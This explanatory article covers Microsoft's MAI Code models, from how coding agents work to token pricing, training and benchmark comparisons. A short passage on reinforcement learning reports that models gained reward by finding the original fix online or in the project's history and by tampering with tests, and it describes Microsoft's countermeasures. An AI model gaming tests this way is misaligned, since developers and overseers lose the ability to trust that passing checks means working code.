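# MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash: Microsoft's coding models of November 2026

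## Coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's reliance on outside models

MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash are language models for programming from Microsoft AI (MAI), the division under Mustafa Suleyman that builds Microsoft's own models. Microsoft released both on 17 November 2026 at its Ignite conference in San Francisco and added them to GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. It also claims that the smaller Flash model matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20%.

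Knowing what a coding model does when a programmer gives it a task makes it easier to judge claims about its quality or price.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until a programming task is done. The model itself only produces text, so it relies on surrounding software, called a harness, to give it tools, show it the code and carry out its commands. GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses.

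In an invented example, a company sells monthly subscriptions, and customers who sign up on 31 January get a renewal date of 3 March. A developer describes the problem to a coding agent and asks for a fix.

1. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model cannot search the company's code itself, so it writes a search command for the word "renewal". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
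2. The model asks for the file that computes the dates. The code adds one to the month and leaves the day alone. That gives 31 February, and the programming language rolls the three surplus days over into March.
3. The model writes an edit that caps the day at 28 whenever the next month is February. The harness changes the file.
4. The model calls for the project's tests, which are small programs that compare the code's output with known right answers. One fails. The error message shows that the test expected 29 February 2028 and got 28 February.
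5. With the error now in the conversation, the model replaces its first attempt with a rule that looks up the last day of the next month and caps the day there. The tests pass, and the model writes a short summary for the developer to review. (The new rule also repairs renewals from 31 March, which nobody had complained about.)

The model handles all this as tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can consider at once, and the request, search results, files and error message must all fit inside. MAI-Code-1-Flash, Microsoft's first coding model under the MAI name, has a window of 256,000 tokens, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card*. That is ample for fixing one bug but far too small for a large company's whole codebase, so the agent searches first and opens only the files it needs.

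The model may also write out some reasoning between steps before it chooses a command. The reasoning effort setting controls how much it writes. With more effort, the model might have caught the leap year in step 3, but it would have used extra tokens at every step, including the easy ones. Some models adjust the amount themselves. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that stays brief on simple requests and reasons at more length on complex ones.

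The harness also affects the result, because a model trained with one set of tools may perform worse with another. Suleyman told Semafor in June 2026 that tuning the model to the harness was very important, and that Microsoft does this partly by collecting "trajectories", records of how people use the tools. A good score inside Copilot is therefore weaker evidence of how well the model would perform in another harness.

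Benchmarks give agents many tasks of this kind and report a pass rate, the share that a model completes to the benchmark's standard. Microsoft's 96% is not a pass rate. The engineer Aleinikov's *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (2026) gives Microsoft's own averages as 63.2% for MAI Code 2 and 65.3% for Opus 5.5, which puts MAI Code 2 at a little under 97% of Opus 5.5's average. On those averages, both models fail more than a third of the time.

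### Why cheap tokens can make an expensive fix

AI companies quote prices per million tokens, usually with a higher rate for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The cost of a task depends on both the price and the number of tokens used, which varies a great deal between models because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step.

Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens of commands and results. The model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 5,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 after *n* steps. The total is 275,000 tokens after ten steps and 1,050,000 after twenty, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the number of tokens read.

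Suppose two hypothetical models work on the same bug. Model A costs $2 per million tokens and works inefficiently, taking twenty steps, so its reading costs $2.10. Model B costs $5 per million tokens but finishes in ten steps, so its reading costs about $1.38, a third less than Model A's despite a token price two and a half times as high.

This calculation leaves out the tokens the models write and the discount many providers give on text a model has already read in the same conversation. With 90% off repeated text, the bills drop to about 39 cents for model A and 36 cents for model B. If model B took a few more steps, it would cost more than model A, so price lists alone don't show which model is cheaper to use.

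This is why vendors advertise token efficiency alongside their prices. GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026), for instance, advertises that GPT-6.2 Astra finished agentic coding tasks with noticeably fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra did. It is also why cost per task, the average bill for one attempt at a benchmark task, is the more useful figure. Cost per task still has to be read alongside the pass rate, since a failed attempt also costs money and leaves the developer with the bug. Microsoft's "5% of the price" compares costs per task, and Aleinikov points out that it depends on a half-price launch rate.

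### Mixture-of-experts and active parameters

The lowest price a company can afford to charge per token depends on what each token costs to process. Processing a token involves arithmetic with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. As a rule of thumb, it performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

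A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of that work. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts". For each token, a small router scores the experts and passes the token only to the few with the highest scores. The experts' specialties develop during training and often match no category a person would recognise, such as Python or databases. The parameters used to process a given token are called the active parameters.

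MAI-Code-1-Flash uses under 4% of its parameters for each token. Its model card lists 137 billion parameters in total, and Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* puts the number of active ones at 5 billion. By the rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter, the model needs roughly 10 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need about 274 billion. It also answers faster than the dense model would, because the chips have fewer parameters to fetch from memory for each token.

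Using only some of the experts for each token reduces computation but not memory. The next token may go to different experts, so all 137 billion parameters have to stay loaded, which takes 137 gigabytes at one byte each. That is a lot for one person's computer, but Microsoft can spread the cost over the thousands of programmers who use Copilot on the same machines. Lower running costs don't necessarily mean lower prices, because the seller decides how much of the saving to pass on.

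### GitHub Copilot and its model picker

GitHub, the code-hosting service that Microsoft bought in 2018, launched Copilot in 2021 as a tool that used an OpenAI model to suggest the next lines of a program. In October 2024 GitHub announced that users would also be able to choose models from Anthropic and Google, and Copilot has since become largely a way to use other companies' models through GitHub's harness.

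GitHub often adds outside models to Copilot's menu. On 1 July 2026 it added Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the menu's first open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (GitHub, 2026). GitHub runs it on Microsoft's Azure cloud and bills it at the provider's list price. In its weekly summary before Ignite, GitHub (2026) announced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol arrived on 17 November, so MAI Code 2 launched on the same day as the successor to the OpenAI model that Microsoft had compared it with.

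Users choose a model from a menu called the model picker, which is available in code editors such as Visual Studio Code and JetBrains, on the command line, on GitHub's website and in its phone apps. GitHub charges for the MAI models by usage (GitHub, 2026), so a customer's bill depends on the model and the number of tokens it uses.

Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Microsoft's models available to more people, and with fewer obstacles, than some competing models. By default, the MAI models are on for business customers unless an administrator has opted out, but administrators have to turn on Claude Fable 5.2, which requires data retention by default. MAI Code 2 Flash is also available on the free and student plans, whereas GitHub limits Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to its more expensive plans. GitHub may have good reasons for each of these choices, cost above all.

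### Why Microsoft began to train its own

For years Microsoft had little need of its own large models. It had funded OpenAI early, secured exclusive rights to its models and used them to expand its cloud business. In exchange, Microsoft accepted a contract that barred it from pursuing frontier AI independently until late 2025, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. A renegotiated agreement then lifted the bar and left Microsoft with licence rights to OpenAI's models through 2032.

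That gave Microsoft permission and a deadline. In November 2025 it formed the MAI Superintelligence team under Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind who had joined Microsoft in 2024. Fortune (2025) described the team's slogan, "humanist superintelligence", as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft was blunter about its commercial reasons in June 2026, when the team released its first seven models, including MAI-Code-1-Flash.

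By then Suleyman was concerned about the cost of Anthropic's models. Microsoft still had discounted access to OpenAI's models but no comparable deal with Anthropic, whose Claude models had become the default for coding in many companies. Suleyman called Anthropic "extremely expensive" in a Bloomberg interview reported by The Next Web, and said that Microsoft aimed to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". He added that many people inside Microsoft were each spending millions of dollars on tokens.

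Customers were also struggling with the cost of AI. Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool. Walmart limited access to its internal assistant after use exceeded expectations. A cheaper model would therefore lower Microsoft's own costs and give it something to sell to companies trying to reduce theirs.

Semafor reported that Microsoft had also told employees in some divisions that they would lose access to Claude Code and should use Copilot instead. The sources said Microsoft wanted to spend less on tokens and to improve its own product, which needs records of real use. Some employees were annoyed and saw the change as plain cost-cutting. Their annoyance is weak evidence that Copilot was not yet an equal replacement for Claude Code.

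In June, Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft's models matched the state of the art from a few months earlier. Microsoft said its flagship model at the time, MAI-Thinking-1, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark, but Anthropic had already released two more advanced models. Microsoft planned to compete on price. It was designing its own chips to run its models efficiently, and Suleyman argued that the combination could make it the cheapest company at the frontier.

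Suleyman told Reuters at Ignite that building specialised models for separate fields lets Microsoft cut costs while it catches up, and that the company now has a system for improving both performance and price with each release, according to 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) says Microsoft took this approach to programming by building the two models around the coding work its customers do most.

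The strategy's success depends on what that work is like. If most of it resembles the renewal-date bug, most of the spending can move to a cheap specialised model. If the harder tasks are the valuable ones, customers will keep paying for the strongest model they can get, and Microsoft will keep paying Anthropic to supply it. So far Microsoft offers both kinds of model. GitHub added Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot on 9 November, eight days before it added MAI Code 2.

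## June 2026: MAI-Code-1-Flash, the first release

Microsoft released MAI-Code-1-Flash on 2 June 2026, after training it from March to May. Only some individual Copilot users had it at first, and only in Visual Studio Code. They could choose it from the model picker or let Copilot's automatic setting send tasks to it.

MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters in total, but the launch post's figure of "5 billion active parameters" was easy to mistake for the full size. The software developer Willison (2026) mistook the active count for the total with both of Microsoft's new text models, and compared the larger one with models he runs on his laptop. He then posted a correction giving the 137 billion figure. A model with only 5 billion parameters and the same scores would have been a startling result, and many developers could have run it at home.

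### A base from MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft built the model on an unfinished version of MAI-Thinking-1, which has about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes the early training in detail.

Microsoft first pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, about 55% of them code. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and in doing so picks up programming languages, facts and grammar. Mid-training added another 3.55 trillion tokens from the better parts of the same collection, with more mathematics and science. Microsoft also lengthened the passages in two steps, to about 65,000 and then 262,000 tokens, which produced the 256,000-token context window.

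Microsoft left text generated by language models out of both stages and tried to filter AI-written pages from its web data. It also ruled out distillation from other companies' models. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It is a quick way to catch up, but Microsoft argues that it makes a model harder to steer and less robust in later long training runs.

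Microsoft AI changed its public wording on distillation within a week. In an early version of the launch post, it described all its new models as built "with zero distillation". By 8 June it said only that it does not distil from other labs, and it had limited the phrase "from scratch" to its reasoning models.

The narrower wording fits MAI-Code-1-Flash better. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), for the August successor, describes the same training sequence and calls the starting point a "compressed" MAI-Thinking-1 checkpoint with 5 billion active parameters. It doesn't explain the compression, but Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) lists "RKLD synthetic data" from mid-training. RKLD probably stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one model's predictions differ from another's, which developers often use when they distil a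 large model into a small one. If so, Microsoft distilled the coding model from its own larger one.

Microsoft also used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to label and sort the training data and to write plain-language descriptions of public code. This is very different from copying GPT-5's behaviour, but it makes the model a little less Microsoft's own work than the launch post suggests. Willison had hoped that "appropriately licensed" data meant a model trained without an unlicensed crawl of the web. He was disappointed to learn from the technical report that most of the model's web text comes from such a crawl.

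### Learning to work as an agent

After mid-training, a model can continue a half-written file but may not follow requests or write commands that the harness can read. Microsoft addressed this with a light round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses. This was partly to prepare for reinforcement learning, because a model that never makes a valid edit earns no rewards to learn from.

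The next phase was the first to use AI-generated data on a large scale, with about 2 million synthetic agent tasks in two stages, from simpler to more complex. Microsoft's internal models produced material for tasks such as fixing bugs, answering questions about a codebase and following a developer's instructions. Microsoft says it chose synthetic data because good human-labelled examples are scarce and programming tasks need answers that a computer can check.

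The MAI-Thinking-1 report shows how scarce usable real tasks are. Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub. About 4.87 million had suitable tests and a linked bug report or request. Of these, Microsoft could rebuild the software and confirm that the tests worked for only 265,617. Many of the rejected tasks still ran properly but had vague descriptions or weak tests, so Microsoft reused their software for newly invented problems.

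The last stage of training was reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments. The model card gives little detail beyond that number, but the MAI-Thinking-1 report explains how Microsoft builds such environments. Each one contains a project as it stood before a particular fix, a problem statement and hidden tests. Some of the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The others pass both before and after, and check that the model's changes haven't broken anything else. In the renewal-date example, the test that expects 29 February 2028 would be in the first group, and a test for customers who sign up on the 15th would be in the second. The model earns the reward only if both groups pass.

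One success says little about which habits to reinforce, so the training compares many attempts at the same task. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used 128 attempts and gave each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If every attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Microsoft therefore dropped tasks that the model solved more than 80% or less than 10% of the time. As a model improves, it runs out of useful tasks, which helps explain why Microsoft kept rewriting and generating tasks for MAI-Code-1-Flash throughout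 training.

Models can also earn the reward without fixing anything. Microsoft caught models searching the internet for the original fix, retrieving it from the project's stored history and tampering with the tests. It restricted network access, erased the later history and restored the test files before grading, but admits that some kinds of tampering are hard to prevent.

Microsoft trained MAI-Code-1-Flash in Copilot's production harness, the one developers use, whereas MAI-Thinking-1 was trained in a plain loop with two tools, one for running commands and one for replacing text in files. Microsoft also trained MAI-Code-1-Flash on its own responses to real prompts from individual Copilot users who had not opted out. The same prompts helped to train a reward model, which scores answers. A scoring model of some kind is necessary because real requests rarely come with hidden tests.

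### How the model learns to be brief

Microsoft AI credits "adaptive solution length control" for the model's short answers to easy requests. It has not published the formula for MAI-Code-1-Flash, but the one for MAI-Thinking-1 has the same aim. Leaving out a term that keeps the reasoning in English, it is:

reward = task score − 0.25 × pass rate × (length / maximum length)

The pass rate is the share of the model's own attempts at a task that succeed. For a 16,000-token attempt with a 64,000-token maximum, the penalty is 0.05 on a task the model solves 80% of the time. It is about 0.006 on one the model solves 10% of the time, so extra reasoning there barely lowers the reward. When two attempts at the same task both succeed, the shorter one gets the higher reward. The model gradually learns to stop early on familiar work and reason longer on hard problems.

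### Results against Claude Haiku 4.5

Microsoft compared the model with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, on four coding benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug reports in Python projects. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 harder tasks, which often require changes to several files. SWE-Bench Multilingual covers other programming languages. Terminal Bench 2 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. Both models ran in Copilot's harness.

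| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash pass rate | Haiku 4.5 pass rate | MAI-Code-1-Flash tokens | Haiku 4.5 tokens | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 10,800 | 27,300 | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 28,000 | 29,800 | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 15,300 | 17,200 | 11% |
| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 21,600 | 25,000 | 14% |

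The lead on Pro is the most convincing. Treating each task as an independent trial gives a margin of error on the difference between the two models of about 5 points on Pro, 6 on Verified and 15 on Terminal Bench. The real margins are probably somewhat narrower because both models attempted the same tasks. Even so, the 5-point lead on Verified is only 25 tasks, and the 13-point lead on Terminal Bench is about 12 tasks.

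Microsoft AI advertised the model as "solving harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens". The 60% figure is correct for Verified, where MAI-Code-1-Flash and Haiku both had their highest pass rates. The saving almost disappears on Pro, where both had their lowest, because MAI-Code-1-Flash used 2.6 times as many tokens there as on Verified, while Haiku used only 9% more. The length control should produce roughly this pattern, with most of the saving on easier problems.

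The token counts are also too small to include all the text an agent has to process again at each step, so they probably cover only the models' output. A 60% reduction in output tokens may not reduce the total bill by the same percentage.

When Microsoft published results from the same harness again in August, Haiku's score on Verified had risen to 69.8% and its token use had fallen to 20,900, while the figures for MAI-Code-1-Flash stayed the same. That reduced MAI-Code-1-Flash's lead from 5 points to 1.8 and its token saving from 60% to 48%. Microsoft gave no reason for the change.

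Outside coding, MAI-Code-1-Flash beat Haiku on mathematics, science and instruction following. It scored 92.5% against Haiku's 83.3% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 75.0% against 46.1% on IF Bench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Microsoft's launch post also claims a win in visual coding, but in the model card Haiku scored slightly higher, 36.6% to 36.4%, though it used almost twice as many tokens.

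### The trick questions

Microsoft also wrote a test of 186 questions in 34 categories to check whether the model was reasoning or repeating familiar answers. Some questions alter a well-known puzzle, some are impossible, and some leave out information needed to answer them.

Microsoft's example is the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. If two doors hide cars instead and the host reveals one of the cars, staying is the better choice, but a model that has memorised the original will still recommend switching.

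MAI-Code-1-Flash beat Haiku overall and reached 85.8% "adjusted accuracy", a measure the launch post doesn't define. It was good at recognising impossible problems but scored below 50% on "Einstellung traps", named after the psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar method when a different one is needed. The 34 categories average only five or six questions each, so that score may rest on very few answers. Such a weakness would still matter in programming, because a bug can look like a common one but have a different cause.

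### One rival, tested in Microsoft's own harness

Haiku 4.5 was a sensible comparison in price and purpose, but it was seven and a half months old when Microsoft released MAI-Code-1-Flash. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* dates it to 15 October 2025, and Claude Haiku 5.5 has since succeeded it. Microsoft compared its coding model only with Haiku 4.5, which is a narrow comparison given that it compared MAI-Thinking-1 with seven other models.

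The August results added a less favorable comparison, with OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini. MAI-Code-1-Flash led it by 2.4 points on Verified but used more tokens, 10,800 against 9,400. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a later version of the command-line test, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.7% and MAI-Code-1-Flash 51.7%. The launch post for the whole model family had made a more modest claim, calling MAI-Code-1-Flash "comparable to Haiku but cheaper".

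The harness is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Microsoft trained its model with Copilot's tools and then tested both models with them. Anthropic reports 73.3% for Haiku on Verified, which is higher than MAI-Code-1-Flash's 71.6%. According to TechBriefly's *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5 model* (2025), Anthropic used a simple harness with command-line and file-editing tools, allowed up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning and averaged 50 trials. Some of the difference may come from reasoning effort. Microsoft says it gave both models the same settings, but the model card doesn't list them.

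Differences of this size between harnesses are common. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published scores, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76%, 74.6% and 68.4% in three harnesses, a wider spread than MAI-Code-1-Flash's original lead on Verified. To avoid this variation, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in the same basic harness, which none of the models' developers supplied.

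The result on Pro is better supported. Scale AI's benchmark site, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists Haiku at 39.45% in the SWE-Agent harness, about 4 points above its score in Copilot but almost 12 below MAI-Code-1-Flash. However, Hanks (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Pro* that OpenAI audited the public tasks and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Microsoft had good reason to test both models in Copilot. Copilot users get Haiku as it performs there, whatever it can do elsewhere, and at launch MAI-Code-1-Flash was available only in Copilot. The test is therefore the right one for someone choosing between the two in Copilot's menu, and that person does benefit from MAI-Code-1-Flash's training there. But the test doesn't justify the launch post's broader claim that the model "outperforms Claude Haiku 4.5".

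The model may also have had an advantage on SWE-Bench because its training data included variants of the benchmark's tasks, which gave it practice with the format. Microsoft says it removed material that overlapped with its test sets, but practice with well-specified bug reports may help less with the vaguer requests people type.

The model's advantage is smaller in data from actual use, which don't depend on the benchmark's format. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reports that developers accepted the model's code about 10% more often than code from Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 mini, and that its median token use was 10% lower. This isn't a controlled comparison, because developers may have given the models different kinds of work, but 10% is probably a better guide to everyday token savings than 60%.

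## July to October 2026: MAI-Code-1.1-Flash

Microsoft planned to keep MAI-Code-1-Flash in Copilot for only 100 days. It released a successor, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, on 11 August 2026, and GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) set the old model's removal for 10 September. The quick replacement was part of a method that Microsoft calls hill-climbing.

### Hill-climbing, from code to Excel

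In optimisation, hill-climbing means making a small change, measuring the result and keeping the change if the result improves. Microsoft uses the name for a whole product cycle, which Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) shortens to "ship, learn, improve, repeat". For the coding models it works roughly like this:

1. Microsoft releases a model in Copilot, where it controls the harness and can record how people use the model.
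2. It measures what developers do with the model's code and collects their feedback.
3. It builds tests and reinforcement learning environments around the weak points.
4. It trains the model further in the same harness and releases the new version.

Microsoft trains on usage data from consumer plans but not from Copilot Business or Enterprise, according to *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Xu, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code site. Large companies can therefore contribute to this cycle through complaints but not through their programmers' everyday work.

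On 23 July Microsoft AI reported that it had applied the method to a second product by giving the finished MAI-Code-1-Flash more reinforcement learning in Excel. The model chooses an action in a spreadsheet, the software carries it out, a grader scores the output, and training adjusts the model's parameters. Microsoft also wants to sell this kind of training. Microsoft AI's June keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), promoted Frontier Tuning, a service that lets customers adapt MAI models to their own tasks.

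A coding model is a sensible starting point for spreadsheets, since both jobs involve inspecting existing work, changing it with a tool and checking the result. But there is little evidence that it worked well. Microsoft AI says user feedback puts the Excel model on par with GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks", but gives no figures. Common tasks are probably among the easier ones, so both models may be good enough at them. Microsoft also didn't publish a comparison with a general model trained for Excel, so it's unclear how much the coding training helped. The savings are easier to believe, because the model is small enough to run on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips.

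### Measuring a model in use

Xu's post, dated 29 July, explains how Microsoft judges a coding model after release. Code survival is the share of the model's code that remains after ten minutes of active editing. Commit survival is the share that remains when the developer commits (saves a set of changes to the project's history). A turn is one request and its response.

The first results cover developers who chose each model themselves between 2 June and 24 July. The figures are differences from MAI-Code-1-Flash.

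| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code survival | −2% | −3% | +3% | +4% |
| Commit survival | −8% | −8% | +3% | +6% |
| Accept rate | −10% | −7% | +4% | −6% |
| Tokens per turn | −10% | +7% | +67% | +94% |
| Turns per commit | +28% | +17% | +17% | +11% |

Haiku wrote fewer tokens per turn than Microsoft's model, but its users needed more turns to reach a commit. Overall, Haiku used about 15% more tokens per commit, though this estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying two medians. The larger Luna and Kimi models wrote code that lasted slightly better, but they used many more tokens.

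Because people may choose different models for different work, Microsoft also ran A/B tests through Copilot's automatic setting, which picks the model for them. Xu found that, compared with MAI-Code-1-Flash, Haiku had 11% lower two-day repeat use and 11% higher total token use, while GPT-5.4 mini had 6% lower repeat use and 13% higher token use.

That is better evidence that MAI-Code-1-Flash kept users coming back and used fewer tokens. But Xu doesn't report code survival or accept rates from the A/B tests, so the claim that the model wrote better code still depends on the comparison in which users chose their own models.

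### What version 1.1 changed

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash has 138 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, and went through much the same training sequence as its predecessor. Its main new feature is image input, so a developer can paste in a screenshot of a web page and ask for code that reproduces it. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Data Card* lists images among the new training material for this purpose.

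The team also concentrated on command-line work and .NET, Microsoft's platform for building applications, because developers had told Microsoft they cared about both. GitHub made the model available on the command line, on the web and in all the main code editors, and cut its list price by about three-quarters (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft also offered a preview in Foundry, its Azure service for developers, with a limit of 64,000 output tokens, according to *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (Microsoft, 2026).

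Microsoft AI reports that code survival rose 4% and return visits 9%. It doesn't give the starting levels or say whether it tested the two versions on randomly assigned users. If the 4% is a relative change, like the figures in Xu's table, a survival rate of 80%, for example, would have risen to about 83%.

Higher code survival means that developers deleted or rewrote less of the model's work soon after receiving it. This matters because wrong code wastes their time. But many bugs take longer than ten minutes to appear. In the renewal-date example, the first fix capped the day at 28 in every February. Without a test for leap years, that code could easily survive ten minutes of editing and the commit, then fail only in 2028. Survival can also rise because people give a model easier work.

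Return visits show whether people found Copilot worth using again, but not why. Version 1.1 was faster and much cheaper, accepted images and worked in more places. Any of these changes could bring people back even if the model wrote no better code. A randomised test with the same price and features for both versions would separate the causes.

### The announcement and the model card

In its announcement, Microsoft also claims improvements of 22% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 15% on .NET tasks, and 25% fewer tokens per task. The model card has more detail. The table shows pass rates, with average tokens per task in brackets.

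| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 72.6% (8,600) | 71.6% (10,800) | 69.8% (20,900) | 69.2% (9,400) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.9% (17,000) | 51.7% (14,200) | 49.4% (25,500) | 60.7% (21,900) |
| Web app from text (internal) | 74.1% (17,100) | not listed | 11.5% (60,000) | 58.3% (36,400) |
| Web app from screenshot (internal) | 42.1% (10,500) | not listed | 10.0% (33,900) | 39.3% (26,600) |
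| Vision2Web Level 3 | 11.5% (15,100) | not listed | 13.7% (36,500) | 10.1% (3,700) |

The 22% is a relative increase. The score rose 11.2 percentage points, from 51.7% to 62.9%, or from about 46 to 56 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. That is a real gain if repeated runs confirm it, but on a benchmark this small, luck can change the result of a single run by several tasks. The gain on SWE-Bench Verified was one point, or five of 500 tasks, which is too small to mean much.

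So the improvement is largely in the areas Microsoft says it targeted. The announcement places the 22% gain in Copilot's command-line tool, but the card describes the test harness as based on Visual Studio Code. The card has no .NET result.

Tokens per task fell by 20% on SWE-Bench Verified but rose by 20% on Terminal-Bench, so neither benchmark shows the claimed 25% saving. That figure may come from ordinary use in Copilot.

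Version 1.1 may have used more tokens on Terminal-Bench because it solved more problems, not because it was wasteful. The card reports average tokens "per completed task". If that means successful tasks only, the ten extra successes could have raised the average because they were harder, and at about 30,000 tokens each they would account for the whole increase. If the average covers every attempt, dividing it by the pass rate gives about 27,000 tokens per success for both versions.

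Version 1.1 also overtook GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench, where the first version had trailed it by nine points. The new lead is only two tasks, but version 1.1 used 22% fewer tokens. Microsoft left GPT-5.6 Luna out of the card. Xu had included Luna two weeks earlier and found that Luna's code survived better.

The results on web pages and images depend heavily on the test. In Microsoft's two internal tests, version 1.1 beat both rivals with far fewer tokens, though its biggest win was on building web apps from text, which doesn't involve images. Haiku's 11.5% on that test is strangely low next to GPT-5.4 mini's 58.3%, and may reflect trouble with the test's format or tools as well as weaker programming. On Vision2Web, the only test of the three that Microsoft doesn't label internal, Haiku came first and all three models failed more than 85% of the time. Version 1.1 can turn a screenshot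 into a working page fairly often, but not reliably.

### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 has two scores

Haiku's 69.8% on SWE-Bench Verified is 16 tasks better than the 66.6% that Microsoft AI listed in June, although the model had the same name and Microsoft described the harness in the same words. Several things can change a score in this situation:

- **Chance.** Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent may find a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next.
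- **The harness.** Developers keep changing Copilot's instructions, its tools and the way it shortens long conversations.
- **Settings.** A higher reasoning effort, a longer time limit or a larger token allowance can turn failures into successes.
- **Grading.** Some tests pass or fail unpredictably, and repairing a broken test environment can rescue correct answers.

Chance could explain much of the change in pass rate, but it is unlikely to explain the 23% fall in Haiku's average token use, because random variation tends to average out over hundreds of tasks. Microsoft probably changed the harness or the settings in a way that made Haiku more efficient.

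The unchanged figures for MAI-Code-1-Flash suggest that Microsoft copied the June result instead of running the model again. If so, the August card compares a new Haiku run with an old MAI-Code-1-Flash run, even though Microsoft says it used the same harness and settings for all the models.

The command-line scores also changed, but Microsoft had switched from Terminal-Bench 2 to version 2.1 for those tests. MAI-Code-1-Flash's lead over Haiku fell from 13 points to about 2. A small lead on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

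### Fitting the model into a laptop

On 7 October Microsoft released a version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash that runs on a developer's own computer. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes 276 GB. Microsoft shrank it by quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a small set of values so that it needs fewer bits. At 3 bits each:

138 billion parameters × 3 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 52 billion bytes, or 52 GB

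*Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) gives the finished size as 53 GB and describes the model as mixed-precision, meaning that some parameters keep more bits than others. The average is about 3.3 bits per parameter, according to a Korean news report on Microsoft's tests, *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026). At that average, the model takes up about 57 billion bytes, which Windows would display as 53 GB because it counts 1,073,741,824 bytes as a gigabyte.

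Rounding can damage a coding model, since one wrong character may break a program or a command to the harness, but Microsoft's tests found little harm. The small version scored 70.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, nine tasks fewer than the cloud version, and 66.29% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three tasks more. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model better at command-line work, so the extra three tasks are probably luck or an effect of the different setup. That makes the two-task lead over GPT-5.4 mini look even less meaningful.

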